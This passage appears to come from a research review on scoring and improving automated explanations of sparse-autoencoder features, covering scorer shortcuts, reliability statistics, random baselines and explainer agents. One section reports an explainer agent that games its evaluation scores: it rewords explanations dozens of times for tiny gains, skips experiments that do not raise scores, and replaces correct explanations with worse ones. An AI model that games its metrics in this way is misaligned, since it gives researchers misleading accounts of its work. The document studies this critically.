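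Explanations of real features scored higher than those of features from an untrained SAE, and higher than real explanations assigned to the wrong features. Intervention scores were slightly negatively correlated with fuzzing scores, so some features that look uninterpretable from their inputs have a clear effect on the output. Scores were low in early layers and higher in later ones, probably because the later ones are closer to the output.

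An explanation with a high intervention score can still be useless for predicting when a feature is active. The two tests used separate explanations, so the negative correlation is between scores for two different descriptions of each feature.

#### Descriptions based on outputs

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a feature whose input and output have to be described together. The feature is active in text about business and competition, and it promotes words about war. Combined, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

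The team tested two ways of describing the output. VocabProj multiplies the feature's vector v by the matrix W_U that the model uses to turn its last vector into a score for every token:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

Scoring the tokens takes one multiplication and no input text. GPT-4o mini then writes a description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. TokenChange strengthens the feature while the model processes 32 random prompts, then gives GPT-4o mini the 20 tokens whose scores rise most and the 20 whose scores fall most.

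The team compared both with ordinary descriptions based on the strongest activating texts, for thousands of features from four models. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. A description passed if the fitting sentences activated the feature more strongly on average. In the output test, a judge read the description and three sets of texts, one written with the feature strengthened and two with other features strengthened. A description passed if the judge chose the right set, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

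For the SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B's main vectors, the pass rates were:

| Description based on | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 57% | 49% |
| VocabProj | – | 57% |
| TokenChange | – | 55% |
| VocabProj and TokenChange together | 53% | – |
| Activating texts and VocabProj together | 67% | – |

The dashes mark combinations left out here. The ordinary descriptions did worse on the output test, as expected. Adding output tokens also improved the input test by about ten points, which is more surprising. One reason may be that some features respond to the same words they promote. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suggest that a longer description gives the writer more chances to include at least one activating token, in which case part of the gain would come from the test being lenient. They describe the output test as fairly noisy.

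They then read the descriptions of 100 features that had passed both tests. The input and output descriptions were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together, as in the "war" example, and for another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input description. For the remaining 13%, the two had no clear relation. This sample includes only features with good descriptions of both kinds, so the gap between input and output descriptions is probably larger in general.

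Output descriptions can also help with features that have no activating texts. The team took 1,850 Gemma features that Neuronpedia listed as never active and wrote prompts based on the tokens these features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the features from SAEs on the model's main vectors, but 9% of those from SAEs on the feed-forward layers. In most successful cases, the prompt was a single token after the start marker. Since the first few positions often behave unusually, some of these activations may reflect the position more than the token.

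#### Choosing between the two kinds of description

The right kind of description depends partly on the layer. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared two sets of tokens for each feature, using only the model and SAE weights. One set contains the tokens whose vectors the feature's encoder responds to, and the other contains those its decoder promotes. They counted a set as meaningful if its top tokens were similar in both spelling and meaning and clearly stood out from the rest.

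In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in the earliest layers had a meaningful set of input tokens, but almost none did after the first third of the model. Almost no features had a meaningful set of output tokens at the start of the model, but more than 50% did in the last layer. The exact percentages depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose, but the trend held at the other thresholds they tried. On real text, they compared the effects of switching off features in comparable pairs, where only one feature had a meaningful set of output tokens. In 88% to 100% of pairs, switching off that feature changed the score of its top token more than switching off the other did.

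The pattern differed in Gemma 2, which uses the same vectors for reading and writing tokens. Both kinds of set were common in the early and late layers and less common in the middle. A pipeline that switches from input to output descriptions at a fixed depth would therefore suit Llama better than Gemma.

The difference matters most to people who want to steer a model. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each Gemma 2 feature two scores based on the tokens its vector promotes. The input score measures how well those tokens match the tokens where the feature is active, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes when the feature is strengthened. Features with high output scores worked much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

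Some features fit neither an input nor an output description. Liu and Deng point out that a feature can influence which earlier tokens the next attention layer reads from without being tied to any recognisable input or output token. Sun and colleagues found a pair of features in Gemma 2 2B whose activity closely follows the uncertainty of the model's next-token prediction. Switching the pair off made the predictions more certain. Such features mostly promote rare tokens that hardly appeared in training, so VocabProj would give the explainer a list of gibberish.

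## Do the scores measure the explanation at all?

Scores may have a more basic problem than how they treat broad, narrow or incomplete explanations. If the test snippets contain some other clue to the right answer, a scorer could do well with any explanation, including a false one.

### Rules that ignore the explanation

Chen looked for such clues in fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of a GPT-2 Small SAE. In a typical run, a language model had judged 20 activating and five non-activating snippets, each with some tokens marked. The language models averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.838. A rule that accepts a snippet if its centre token is marked and rejects it otherwise had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, although it uses neither the explanation nor the text.

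It works because of how Neuronpedia cuts the snippets. Each is 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of the activating ones the strongest activation is on the ninth token, the centre. The pipeline marks every token with at least 30% of the snippet's highest activation, so it nearly always marks the centre. Non-activating snippets have no activations to mark, so the pipeline picks tokens at random. But it resets its random-number generator to the same seed each time, so the marks fall in the same places in every one, and those places almost never include the centre.

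The number of marks is a second clue. The pipeline gives each non-activating snippet as many marks as the average number of active tokens in the activating snippets, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which the pipeline leaves unmarked in the activating snippets, so non-activating snippets had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones 1.9. A rule based only on the number of marks reached 0.969.

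Chen found similar clues in other test sets:

| Test set | Rule based on one position | Rule based on the number of marks | Language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 Small, 500 features | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B, 12 features | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Delphi's code, GPT-2 Small, 50 features | 0.978 | 0.944 | – |

The Gemma snippets are longer and the strongest activation can be anywhere in them, so the position rule fails, but counting the marks still works. Delphi no longer centres its snippets by default, but it always marks the same position in non-activating snippets and marks that position in only 4.3% of activating ones, so rejecting any snippet with a mark there works.

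There is a limit on how well any rule of this kind can do. Let D be the largest difference between the share of activating snippets and the share of non-activating snippets that have marks of some particular kind, such as a mark on the centre token. A rule that looks only at the marks then has a balanced accuracy of at most

(1 + D) / 2

If the marks follow the same pattern in both groups, D is 0 and no such rule can do better than guessing. A pipeline could make the patterns match by copying the marks of a random activating snippet onto each non-activating one. Chen proposed this but did not test it.

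A different weakness of simulation scores is that predictions can score respectably without any information about individual tokens. The rule mentioned earlier, which predicts activity on the first five texts in OpenAI's files, had a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions on the same 400 neurons. GPT-4 did not see the order of the texts, so it cannot have used it to make its predictions. Knowing only the average activation of each text would give a correlation of 0.288.

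### Did the scorers use the clues?

The language models did much worse than the centre rule, so they were not following it consistently. Chen also checked three scorers, on a smaller set of 50 features, using the few snippets where the clue points to the wrong answer. Each scorer accepted nine or ten of 11 activating snippets with an unmarked centre token, at least as high a rate as for other activating snippets. Each also rejected all five non-activating snippets with a marked centre token. These results show little sign of a shortcut, but 16 snippets per scorer are too few to rule one out.

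The evidence on the number of marks is less clear. Scorers tended to do better on features where the mark-count rule also did better, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. They may have noticed the extra marks, or the extra marks may have made snippets easier to reject. Four random marks are more likely than two to include a token that doesn't fit the explanation, which helps even a scorer that only checks each marked token against the explanation. In that case the scores would still be too high, because the test is easier than it should be.

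The stored runs do not record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the pipeline's code, inferring which version Neuronpedia had used. A wrong guess would change only the positions of the marks in non-activating snippets. If those positions were truly random, 3.6 marks would cover the centre of a 17-token snippet about a fifth of the time, and the centre rule would drop to 0.880. It would then beat the stored scorers on only 523 of 1,001 runs, which could be chance. The mark-count result is more secure because it doesn't depend on positions.

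The clues might raise every feature's score equally and leave the ranking unchanged. To check this, Chen used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev produced simulation scores for 49 features on the stored snippets and on natural windows, which are 64-token stretches of ordinary text cut so that the strongest activation can fall anywhere. The average score was 0.478 on the stored snippets and 0.331 on the natural windows. The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and a test that Chen had specified in advance did not show that the position clue had reordered the features.

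This doesn't prove the rankings are sound. When Chen tried the test on artificial rankings that mixed the clue with the natural scores, it didn't detect the distortion until the clue's weight reached 0.6. The clue also may not explain the whole drop in the average, because the natural windows were longer and contained a different mix of active and inactive text.

Scorers trained on such snippets are more likely to learn the clues. Chen trained a small model on stored snippets and explanations to predict which tokens activate a feature. It scored 0.526 on features it had not seen, while the same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On natural windows, the model trained with explanations scored 0.193.

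### Swapping the explanations

The most direct way to test whether a score depends on the explanation is a shuffled-explanation control, which gives each feature another feature's explanation and keeps everything else the same. On the natural windows, Jev's average simulation score was 0.331 with the true explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The best rule based on a single position scored 0.015. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model than those usually used as scorers, scored 0.194 with the true explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Both scorers were clearly using the explanations on these texts.

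Beating a shuffled explanation is easy, though. The "stop" feature might be given an explanation about Portuguese football. "The word 'stop'" would score far higher than that, even though it covers ten times as many texts as it should. A harder test would be to swap in the explanation of a feature with similar activating texts.

In Chen's results, ten windows per feature were enough to tell a true explanation from a shuffled one, but not to choose reliably between two explanations of the same feature. Each of the 49 features had at least two explanations on Neuronpedia. Jev's top-scoring explanation on the stored snippets was also its top-scoring one on the natural windows for 36 features, or 73%, compared with 48% expected by chance. But when Chen split the windows from a single set into halves, the halves disagreed on the best explanation about as often as the stored snippets and natural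 windows did.

### Would the same feature get the same score again?

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores change when one part of the evaluation changes. They used SAEs on Pythia-160M and on Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model, with roughly 100 to 270 features per test. They varied the corpus (four options), the random draw of snippets (five draws of ten from the 100 strongest), the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini), and the explanation's wording (the original and three paraphrases). Gemini Flash was always the scorer.

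Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation coefficient:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance of the features' underlying scores, and σ²_within is the variance when the same feature is scored repeatedly. If both standard deviations are 0.1, the coefficient is 0.5. If the within-feature standard deviation is 0.2 instead, the coefficient falls to 0.2. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or more as good. Estimates can be slightly negative when the features' average scores differ by less than expected from noise alone.

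In the table, the first number in each pair is for Pythia and the second for Apertus. Purity is the score from FADE.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of snippets | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
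| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Some of the variation between corpora may be real, since a feature for program comments could be easy to explain from code and hard to explain from Wikipedia. But reliability was also poor between two collections of general web text, where such a difference is less likely.

Simulation scores were almost completely unreliable across different draws of snippets. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. Explanations this similar can't have caused such a large difference in simulation scores, so the test texts or the scoring must have.

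This result probably exaggerates how noisy simulation scoring has to be. The average simulation score over all Pythia features ranged from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another, and the Apertus averages rose and fell in the same order. Independent random draws would not produce such shifts in averages over more than a hundred features. Something must have affected all the features in a draw together, perhaps a shared random seed that picked snippets of the same rank for every feature. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing these shared shifts would raise the coefficients to about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus, which is still very low.

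The published simulation prompt also has the simulator give one number per text instead of one per token. If each score is a correlation over only ten or twenty texts, a weak explanation's score would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 from chance alone. Standard token-level simulation on more snippets might be much more reliable.

Fuzzing's low reliability under paraphrase (0.24 and 0.27) should be read with similar caution. Average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, hardly above the 0.5 expected from guessing, whereas Paulo and colleagues reported medians of about 0.75. When nearly every feature scores close to chance, there are few real differences between features for the coefficient to measure. The result shows that this version of fuzzing worked badly, but it is weaker evidence that rewording an explanation would change its score in a pipeline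 where fuzzing works.

Simulation and detection scores were stable when explanations were paraphrased, but this alone doesn't show that they depend on what the explanations mean. A scorer that doesn't use the explanation at all, such as Chen's centre rule, would give every paraphrase exactly the same score. Stability under paraphrase is evidence that a score reflects meaning only if the score also drops when the explanations are shuffled.

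Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three types of SAE. SAE type accounted for at most 15% of the variance in any score, and usually 3% or less. A difference between two papers' average scores may therefore reflect their pipelines more than their SAEs.

### Random features with good scores

Even a repeatable score that depends on the explanation doesn't necessarily show that the feature is worth explaining. Two studies tested this by scoring features that should mean little.

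In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some parts restricted to random values, or close to them. GPT-4o mini explained 200 features of each SAE, then tried to pick out the activating texts from 50 activating and 50 random ones. In a single run, its accuracy was 0.90 for ordinary SAEs and 0.87 for the best restricted version.

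That version was only partly random. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and in this version the encoder trained freely. The decoder directions started out random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. They could still change a lot, because a direction can meet that requirement and have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with almost any target. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

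Fixing the encoder at random values is a stricter test. The SAE can still learn its decoder directions, but it can control when a feature is active only through the activation threshold. In this version, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. That some did is still notable, and it resembles the earlier finding that people see patterns in the top sentences for random directions in BERT. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not as a verdict on SAEs.

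In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had Llama 3.1 70B explain and score 100 features from each. In the larger models, fuzzing scores were close to those for the trained models. The gap was wider in small models.

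As a control, the team gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests where the high scores come from. A randomised transformer still starts from the same vector whenever it processes the word "papers", so an SAE can find a feature for "papers" even though the model has learned nothing. To measure how closely a feature is tied to particular tokens, Heap and colleagues used the entropy

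H = −Σ p_t log p_t

where p_t is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t in its strongest snippets. A feature active on a single token has an entropy of 0. Entropy tended to be lower in the randomised models than in the trained ones, and only in the trained ones did it rise in later layers. In the randomised models, features spread over many tokens generally got low scores. Some features of the trained model had both a high entropy and a high score, which is what one would expect of features that track ideas.

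So similar averages can come from very different kinds of features, and a good explanation of a feature doesn't show that the model learned it. The explanation itself may still be accurate. For example, "The word 'papers'" may accurately explain a feature in a random model, and it would easily score higher than a shuffled explanation.

Some of the explanations were poor too. Heap and colleagues list a random sample of features, including three from randomised models whose strongest snippets all share one token:

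| Token in the strongest snippets | Explanation, shortened |
|---|---|
| "Stark" | People or entities with authority over something |
| "Christian" | Proper nouns, objects or places, often related to religion or technology |
| "lat" | Nouns or adjectives in various contexts |

Weaker activations may account for some of this breadth, but none of the explanations identifies the token that activates the feature most strongly. Like other broad explanations, "proper nouns" could still score well on fuzzing.

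### What a score needs beside it

Chen recommends publishing every score next to the best score achieved on the same test items by a rule that ignores the explanation. If the rule scores higher, the problem is with the items, and the explanation's score can't show whether the explanation is good or bad.

The shuffled-explanation control can detect clues that nobody thought to look for, because it leaves them all in place, but it can also miss some. A scorer given an explanation about football might reject every snippet about "stop" and score 0.5, even if it would use the marks to decide doubtful cases when the explanation seemed relevant. A score therefore needs both comparisons.

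It also needs repeated draws. If a single draw has reliability R, the average of k independent draws has reliability

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Based on the detection figures, reaching 0.5 would take about five draws for Pythia and 13 for Apertus, and reaching 0.75 would take about 14 and 39. That takes a lot of compute for a whole SAE but is feasible for a handful of features that a researcher plans to rely on. An average over thousands of features needs fewer draws, unless something shifts all the scores in a draw together, as apparently happened with the simulation scores.

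Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report at least one such measure of stability, along with the corpus, how they chose snippets, the number of draws and the exact explainer. A claim about the SAE itself, rather than its explanations, also needs a random baseline. Korznikov and colleagues' version with a fixed encoder is more informative here, because the encoder determines which texts activate a feature, which is what the explanation describes.

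## Do better explainers remove the errors or exchange them?

Delphi's explainer reads one set of snippets and writes one explanation. Newer explainers can run experiments on a feature, learn from its activations, or read its vector without seeing any snippets. They correct some of the known errors, but most of them revise an explanation until its score improves, and every score fails to penalize some kind of error.

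### Human experts, an agent and Delphi

After their audit, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared Delphi with an agent and with human interpretability researchers. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which also wrote Delphi's explanations. It could read snippets from any activation level, see which tokens a feature promotes, and write sentences to test a hypothesis. It could also strengthen the feature while Gemma 2 2B generated text, and score a draft before revising it. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, thousands of times more than Delphi, for which Paulo and colleagues reported a cost of $200 per million features. The human experts could test prompts and strengthen features on Neuronpedia.

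The average scores on 27 features were:

| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Highest score on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 features |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 features |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 feature |

The human explanations lost almost entirely on detection and fuzzing. Delphi's explanation "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while the human version, which specified "so" or "thus" before "far" and "to" before "date", scored 59%. For the feature that anticipates words related to applications, the human explanation described this effect and scored 55%, while Delphi's described the input and scored 85.5%.

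The agent did well in some targeted runs on features that Delphi had explained wrongly. For example, it recognised that one feature responded to television-related nouns, which Delphi had attributed to the preposition "on". But it also focused on raising its scores. On one feature it tested four theories, then reworded its explanation 45 times for a gain of 2% without investigating further. It rarely strengthened features to see their effect, since describing that effect did not raise its scores. In several runs it found the correct explanation partway through and then replaced it with a worse one.

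As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's. A simple script beat both the agent and Delphi by trying several ways of writing an explanation and keeping the highest-scoring result. Parkhamchuk and Payne concluded that every approach they tried drifted towards gaming the scores.

They also grouped the features by token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its most common token. The "best" column takes the highest of the three scores for each feature.

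| Token concentration | Features | Best | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | 5 | 91.6% | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 89.3% | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 79.0% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 76.7% | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% |

The best score falls from 91.6% to 76.7% as activations spread over more tokens. Three of the four groups have only five features, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction makes sense because a feature that responds mostly to one word is easy to describe and score.

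### Why did the human explanations score so badly?

Parkhamchuk and Payne think the human explanations were better and that the scorer could not apply the qualifications in them. The "so far" feature supports this. A scorer that followed either Delphi's explanation or the human one would accept every snippet containing "so far". Under the human explanation it would also accept "thus far" and "to date", but that could explain a score 38 points lower only if the test included many inactive snippets with those two phrases. The scorer probably misapplied the human explanation, perhaps because that explanation describes individual tokens and the detection test doesn't mark any.

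Another human explanation, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, where an irrelevant explanation would score about 50%. Reversing every detection answer would have given 69.5%, so the explanation carried some information, but the scorer misapplied it. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the explanation was accurate when they tested it by hand.

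They also suggest that many features have no clean description, because SAEs split concepts, leave gaps in them or combine several in one feature. This could explain why even the best scores fall for less concentrated features, but not why the humans did worse than Delphi, since a feature with no clean description should lower every explainer's score. The humans trailed Delphi by more on the most concentrated features, which should be the easiest to describe, than on the least concentrated (19.5 points versus 16.7).

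Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde (2026), in *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, give further evidence against a fixed ceiling on explanation quality. Their agents write a hypothesis, test it on new text and revise it. On hard-to-interpret features, this raised prediction accuracy by 7.7% over existing methods. One feature that had seemed opaque to the team turned out to activate on tokens that express parallels between concepts. Repeated attempts can therefore improve the descriptions of at least some hard features.

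The remaining possibility is that the human explanations were worse. The experts wrote them to meet Parkhamchuk and Payne's five criteria, which include covering edge cases and effects on the output, but an explanation can address all five and still be inaccurate. People also find patterns that aren't there, as the annotators did with random directions in BERT.

Four experiments would help to separate these readings:

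- **Apply the explanation without a scorer.** A text search for "so far", "thus far" and "to date" would measure precision and recall directly.
- **Shorten the human explanation without changing its content.** If "'so far', 'thus far' or 'to date'" scored as well as Delphi's version, the wording was the problem.
- **Use people or a stronger model as the scorer.** If the qualified explanations then gained more than the broad ones, the original scorer was the limit.
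- **Give the scorer labelled examples instead of an explanation.** If it still could not sort new snippets, the feature may have no pattern that this scorer can use.

He and colleagues ran something close to the third experiment while testing SAEExplainer, although none of their explanations came from people. Three annotators each judged 50 features. For each feature, they read an explanation and chose which of two similar texts fitted it better. One text strongly activated the feature and the other didn't activate it at all. The annotators averaged 31.0 correct answers with Neuronpedia's default explanations, 40.7 with Claude's and 43.7 with SAEExplainer's, which tend to be more specific, compared with 25 expected from guessing. So people can use detailed explanations to reject near misses, which a test with random negatives seldom requires.

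### Agents that test their own explanations

The agents in other projects get much of their feedback from texts they write themselves. In *SAGE*, GPT-5 reads ten snippets that strongly activate the feature and proposes four explanations. For each one, it writes a text that should activate the feature, then uses the measured activation to decide whether to accept, reject or refine the explanation, or try a different text. The final answer can combine several accepted explanations, which helps with features that have more than one meaning.

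The test covered 120 features from three models. Averaged over all layers, the share of written texts that activated the feature rose from 0.30 with Neuronpedia's explanations to 0.59. The accuracy of predictions on existing text rose much less, from 0.64 to 0.71. This fits a method that mainly makes explanations more precise. For example, an explanation about English contractions with "n't" became one about "can't" after tests in which "won't" and "don't" did not activate the feature. An explanation about land-based habitats became one about the word "terrestrial" and fragments of it.

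Both corrections look right, but this test, like any generation test, can miss an explanation that is too specific. An agent whose explanation is "'stop' after 'don't'" has no reason to try "can't stop", which it would have to do to widen the explanation.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, address this with an agent called DAFI, which also writes near misses that should not activate the feature. Its input score is the harmonic mean

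S = 2AB / (A + B)

where A is the share of fitting texts that activate the feature and B the share of near misses that don't. If the explanation is "'stop' after 'don't'" and the agent writes "I can't stop" as a near miss, the feature activates and B falls. The score can therefore punish a narrow explanation, provided that the agent thinks of the right near miss. On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE 78.3%.

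DAFI's rules for repairing an explanation may undo some of this benefit. When A is low, the agent narrows the explanation to the token pattern it has observed. When B is low, it adds exclusions and writes harder near misses. But a low B means that the feature is active on texts the explanation doesn't cover, which usually calls for a wider explanation rather than more exclusions. If a repair raises one score but lowers another, the agent returns to the best earlier version.

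DAFI avoids one error that Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent made. It writes a separate description of the feature's effect on the output and scores it separately, so describing that effect is no longer penalized. The output score rises when a description covers tokens that the feature promotes and falls when it covers tokens that the feature suppresses. DAFI scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for the TokenChange method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. Among 215 features with good input and output descriptions, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7%. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai.

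Agents can seem to improve explanations more than they do, because several revisions are compared with one original. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent revise an explanation up to four times and ranked all the versions on seven measures. If four revisions and the original were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance. A revision came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

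Their individual cases are more convincing. For one feature, the original explanation was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, and the revisions added that the text was informal French. Most improvements came in the first one or two rounds, which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando take as a sign that the agent mainly adds missing conditions and narrows overly broad explanations.

### Training an explainer on activations

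He and colleagues' SAEExplainer builds the feedback into training, so the finished explainer needs no experiments. It is a language model that receives a feature's vector in place of snippets. Training has two stages. The model first learns from 10,000 to 40,000 Neuronpedia explanations, depending on the SAE. It then goes through the following loop with new features:

1. The explainer writes six candidate explanations for a feature.
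2. Another language model writes four short texts from each candidate.
3. The target model processes the texts, and the candidate's reward is the feature's highest activation on any of the four.
4. The candidate with the highest reward becomes the preferred answer. The rejected answer is the best of those that scored at least 15% lower, or the worst candidate if there are none.
5. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, using a method called direct preference optimisation.

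After the first training pass, the improved explainer writes new candidates for a second pass. The choice of rejected answers matters because a rejected answer can sound plausible yet fail to activate the feature. Ordinary training on Neuronpedia explanations includes no such negative examples.

The Dart and "Hates" features show the two kinds of error this feedback can correct. For Dart, SAEExplainer narrowed an overly broad explanation about web development. For "Hates", it replaced GPT-5's explanation about third-person verbs, which the feature does not track. A sentence listing three film titles with "Hates" raised the activation to 12.4, about four times the highest value on record. In another case, the explanation changed from "HTML tags and their attributes" to the tags for superscript text. None of the texts written from the original explanation activated the feature strongly enough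 to count, but all of those written from the final one did.

SAEExplainer had the highest generation score in all six combinations of model and layer. The score is the share of ten new texts that activated the feature to at least half of its recorded maximum. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, SAEExplainer scored 58%, compared with 34% for Neuronpedia's default explanations and 56% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. It was also less likely to give unrelated features similar explanations. He and colleagues found that 3.7% of pairs of features with very different vectors had unusually similar explanations, compared with 15.9% for Neuronpedia.

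#### Which bias does the reward teach?

The reward is a generation score, so it cannot penalize an explanation for leaving things out. It differs from precision in two further ways because it uses only the highest of four activations.

The reward only partly penalizes broad explanations. If 30% of the texts written from "the word 'stop'" activated the feature, at least one of four would activate it 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). The reward clearly penalizes an explanation only when almost none of its texts activate the feature, as with "HTML tags".

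It also favours whatever activates the feature most strongly. In the invented version of the "stop" feature, "don't stop" has an average strength of 10 and the other two phrases an average of 8. The expected maximum would be about 11.5 for four texts written from "'stop' after 'don't'", and about 11.0 for four written from the correct explanation with the contractions in their usual proportions. Random differences between texts could easily hide the incomplete explanation's advantage of around 4%. The pressure would be much stronger for a feature whose second meaning activates it only a tenth as strongly as the first.

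He and colleagues acknowledge a related trade-off. When they increased the number of candidate explanations from two to ten, the generation score rose and the output score fell. They suggest that choosing from more candidates favours explanations with very strong activations over those that capture the feature's broader meaning. They ran this comparison on one layer of one model, and it doesn't measure recall.

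None of SAEExplainer's automatic measures starts from real activating text and checks whether the explanation covers it. The human test does, but only with strongly activating examples, on which overly specific explanations do well. SAEExplainer probably reduces broad and false explanations, as its cases suggest, but the evidence does not show how many of its explanations are now too specific.

Training on detection scores would create the opposite pressure. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent was not trained on them, but it had access to its scores while it worked, and its results suggest what such training might produce.

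### Reading the feature's direction

If an explainer reads a feature's vector instead of snippets, unrepresentative snippets cannot bias its explanation. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) explained features from their vectors without any training in *Self-explaining SAE features*. They asked Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X" and replaced the model's vector at "X" with the feature's decoder direction. The model then defined the feature as if it were a word.

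The results depended heavily on the strength of the inserted vector. When the vector was too weak, the model gave contradictory and false explanations. When it was too strong, the model gave generic answers, such as a definition that would fit any word or phrase.

Even at a good strength, the model tended to give the meaning of a word without naming it. One feature was most active on the word "compile", and the model described the concept of compiling. Another responded to words beginning with "Char", and the model offered "a give or gift", apparently derived from "charity". Both explanations are more abstract than the features they describe.

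To measure how much this mattered, Kharlapenko and colleagues checked 100 features on which their self-explanations disagreed with Neuronpedia's explanations. When an explanation only had to describe the right meaning, the self-explanation alone was correct for 33 features and Neuronpedia's alone for 9. Under a stricter standard, the numbers were 20 and 21. Neuronpedia's explanations were a weak baseline because GPT-3.5 wrote them from a few strongly activating snippets. Asking the model to repeat "X" four times instead of defining it recovered some of the words missing from the self-explanations.

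*SAEVerbalizer* describes a trained version for Gemma 3. It adds the feature's decoder direction v to the model's vectors h at the last four tokens of the prompt:

h′ = h + α n v / ‖v‖

where n is the average length of those vectors and α is 0.2. The model then learns to write the matching Neuronpedia explanation. Once trained this way, it is far less sensitive to strength, and its results hardly change for values of α between 0.1 and 1.

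The explanations used for training are a serious limitation. The team inspected 200 random features of one SAE and found no coherent pattern in the strongest snippets for 155 of them. Neuronpedia's explanations were accurate for 23 of the other 45 and inaccurate for 22. The team therefore used its language-model filter to keep only features with a consistent pattern and an explanation that fitted it. The filter also removes most features with several meanings, and it can't detect explanations that are too specific because it is given only strong snippets.

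The evaluation misses similar errors. For the largest model, trained on 48,000 explanations, a judge found that the new explanation agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% of features that had passed the training filter, 56% of a stricter selection, and 80.5% of a set that the SAE's training prioritizes. But the judge was told to count two explanations as agreeing if one is a subset of the other. "Plural nouns" and "plural nouns in algebra" would count as agreeing, so the measure can't detect the most common errors in scope.

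Some of the published examples correct Neuronpedia's explanations. Neuronpedia explained one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model answered "forever", the token on which the feature was consistently most active. Other answers seem to complete a common phrase. For a feature most active on "utmost", the model wrote "utmost importance", although the snippets also paired "utmost" with respect, care and precision.

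#### Can a student correct its teacher?

An explainer can score higher than the imperfect explanations it was trained on. Li and colleagues' explainer for Llama 3.1 8B averaged a simulation score of 0.45, compared with 0.43 for the Neuronpedia explanations of the same features. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) reports a larger gain from training only a small adapter that adjusts the feature's vector before the model reads it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the adapter's detection F1 was 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the original explanations. One of the original explanations was so generic that 51 features shared it.

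A likely reason is that chance errors differ from feature to feature, so they give the explainer no consistent pattern to learn. It learns what the explanations of similar vectors have in common, which is more often correct. A systematic bias recurs across features, so it is easy to learn. If 70 of 100 training explanations for features like "stop" name only the word, the explainer will probably name only the word too.

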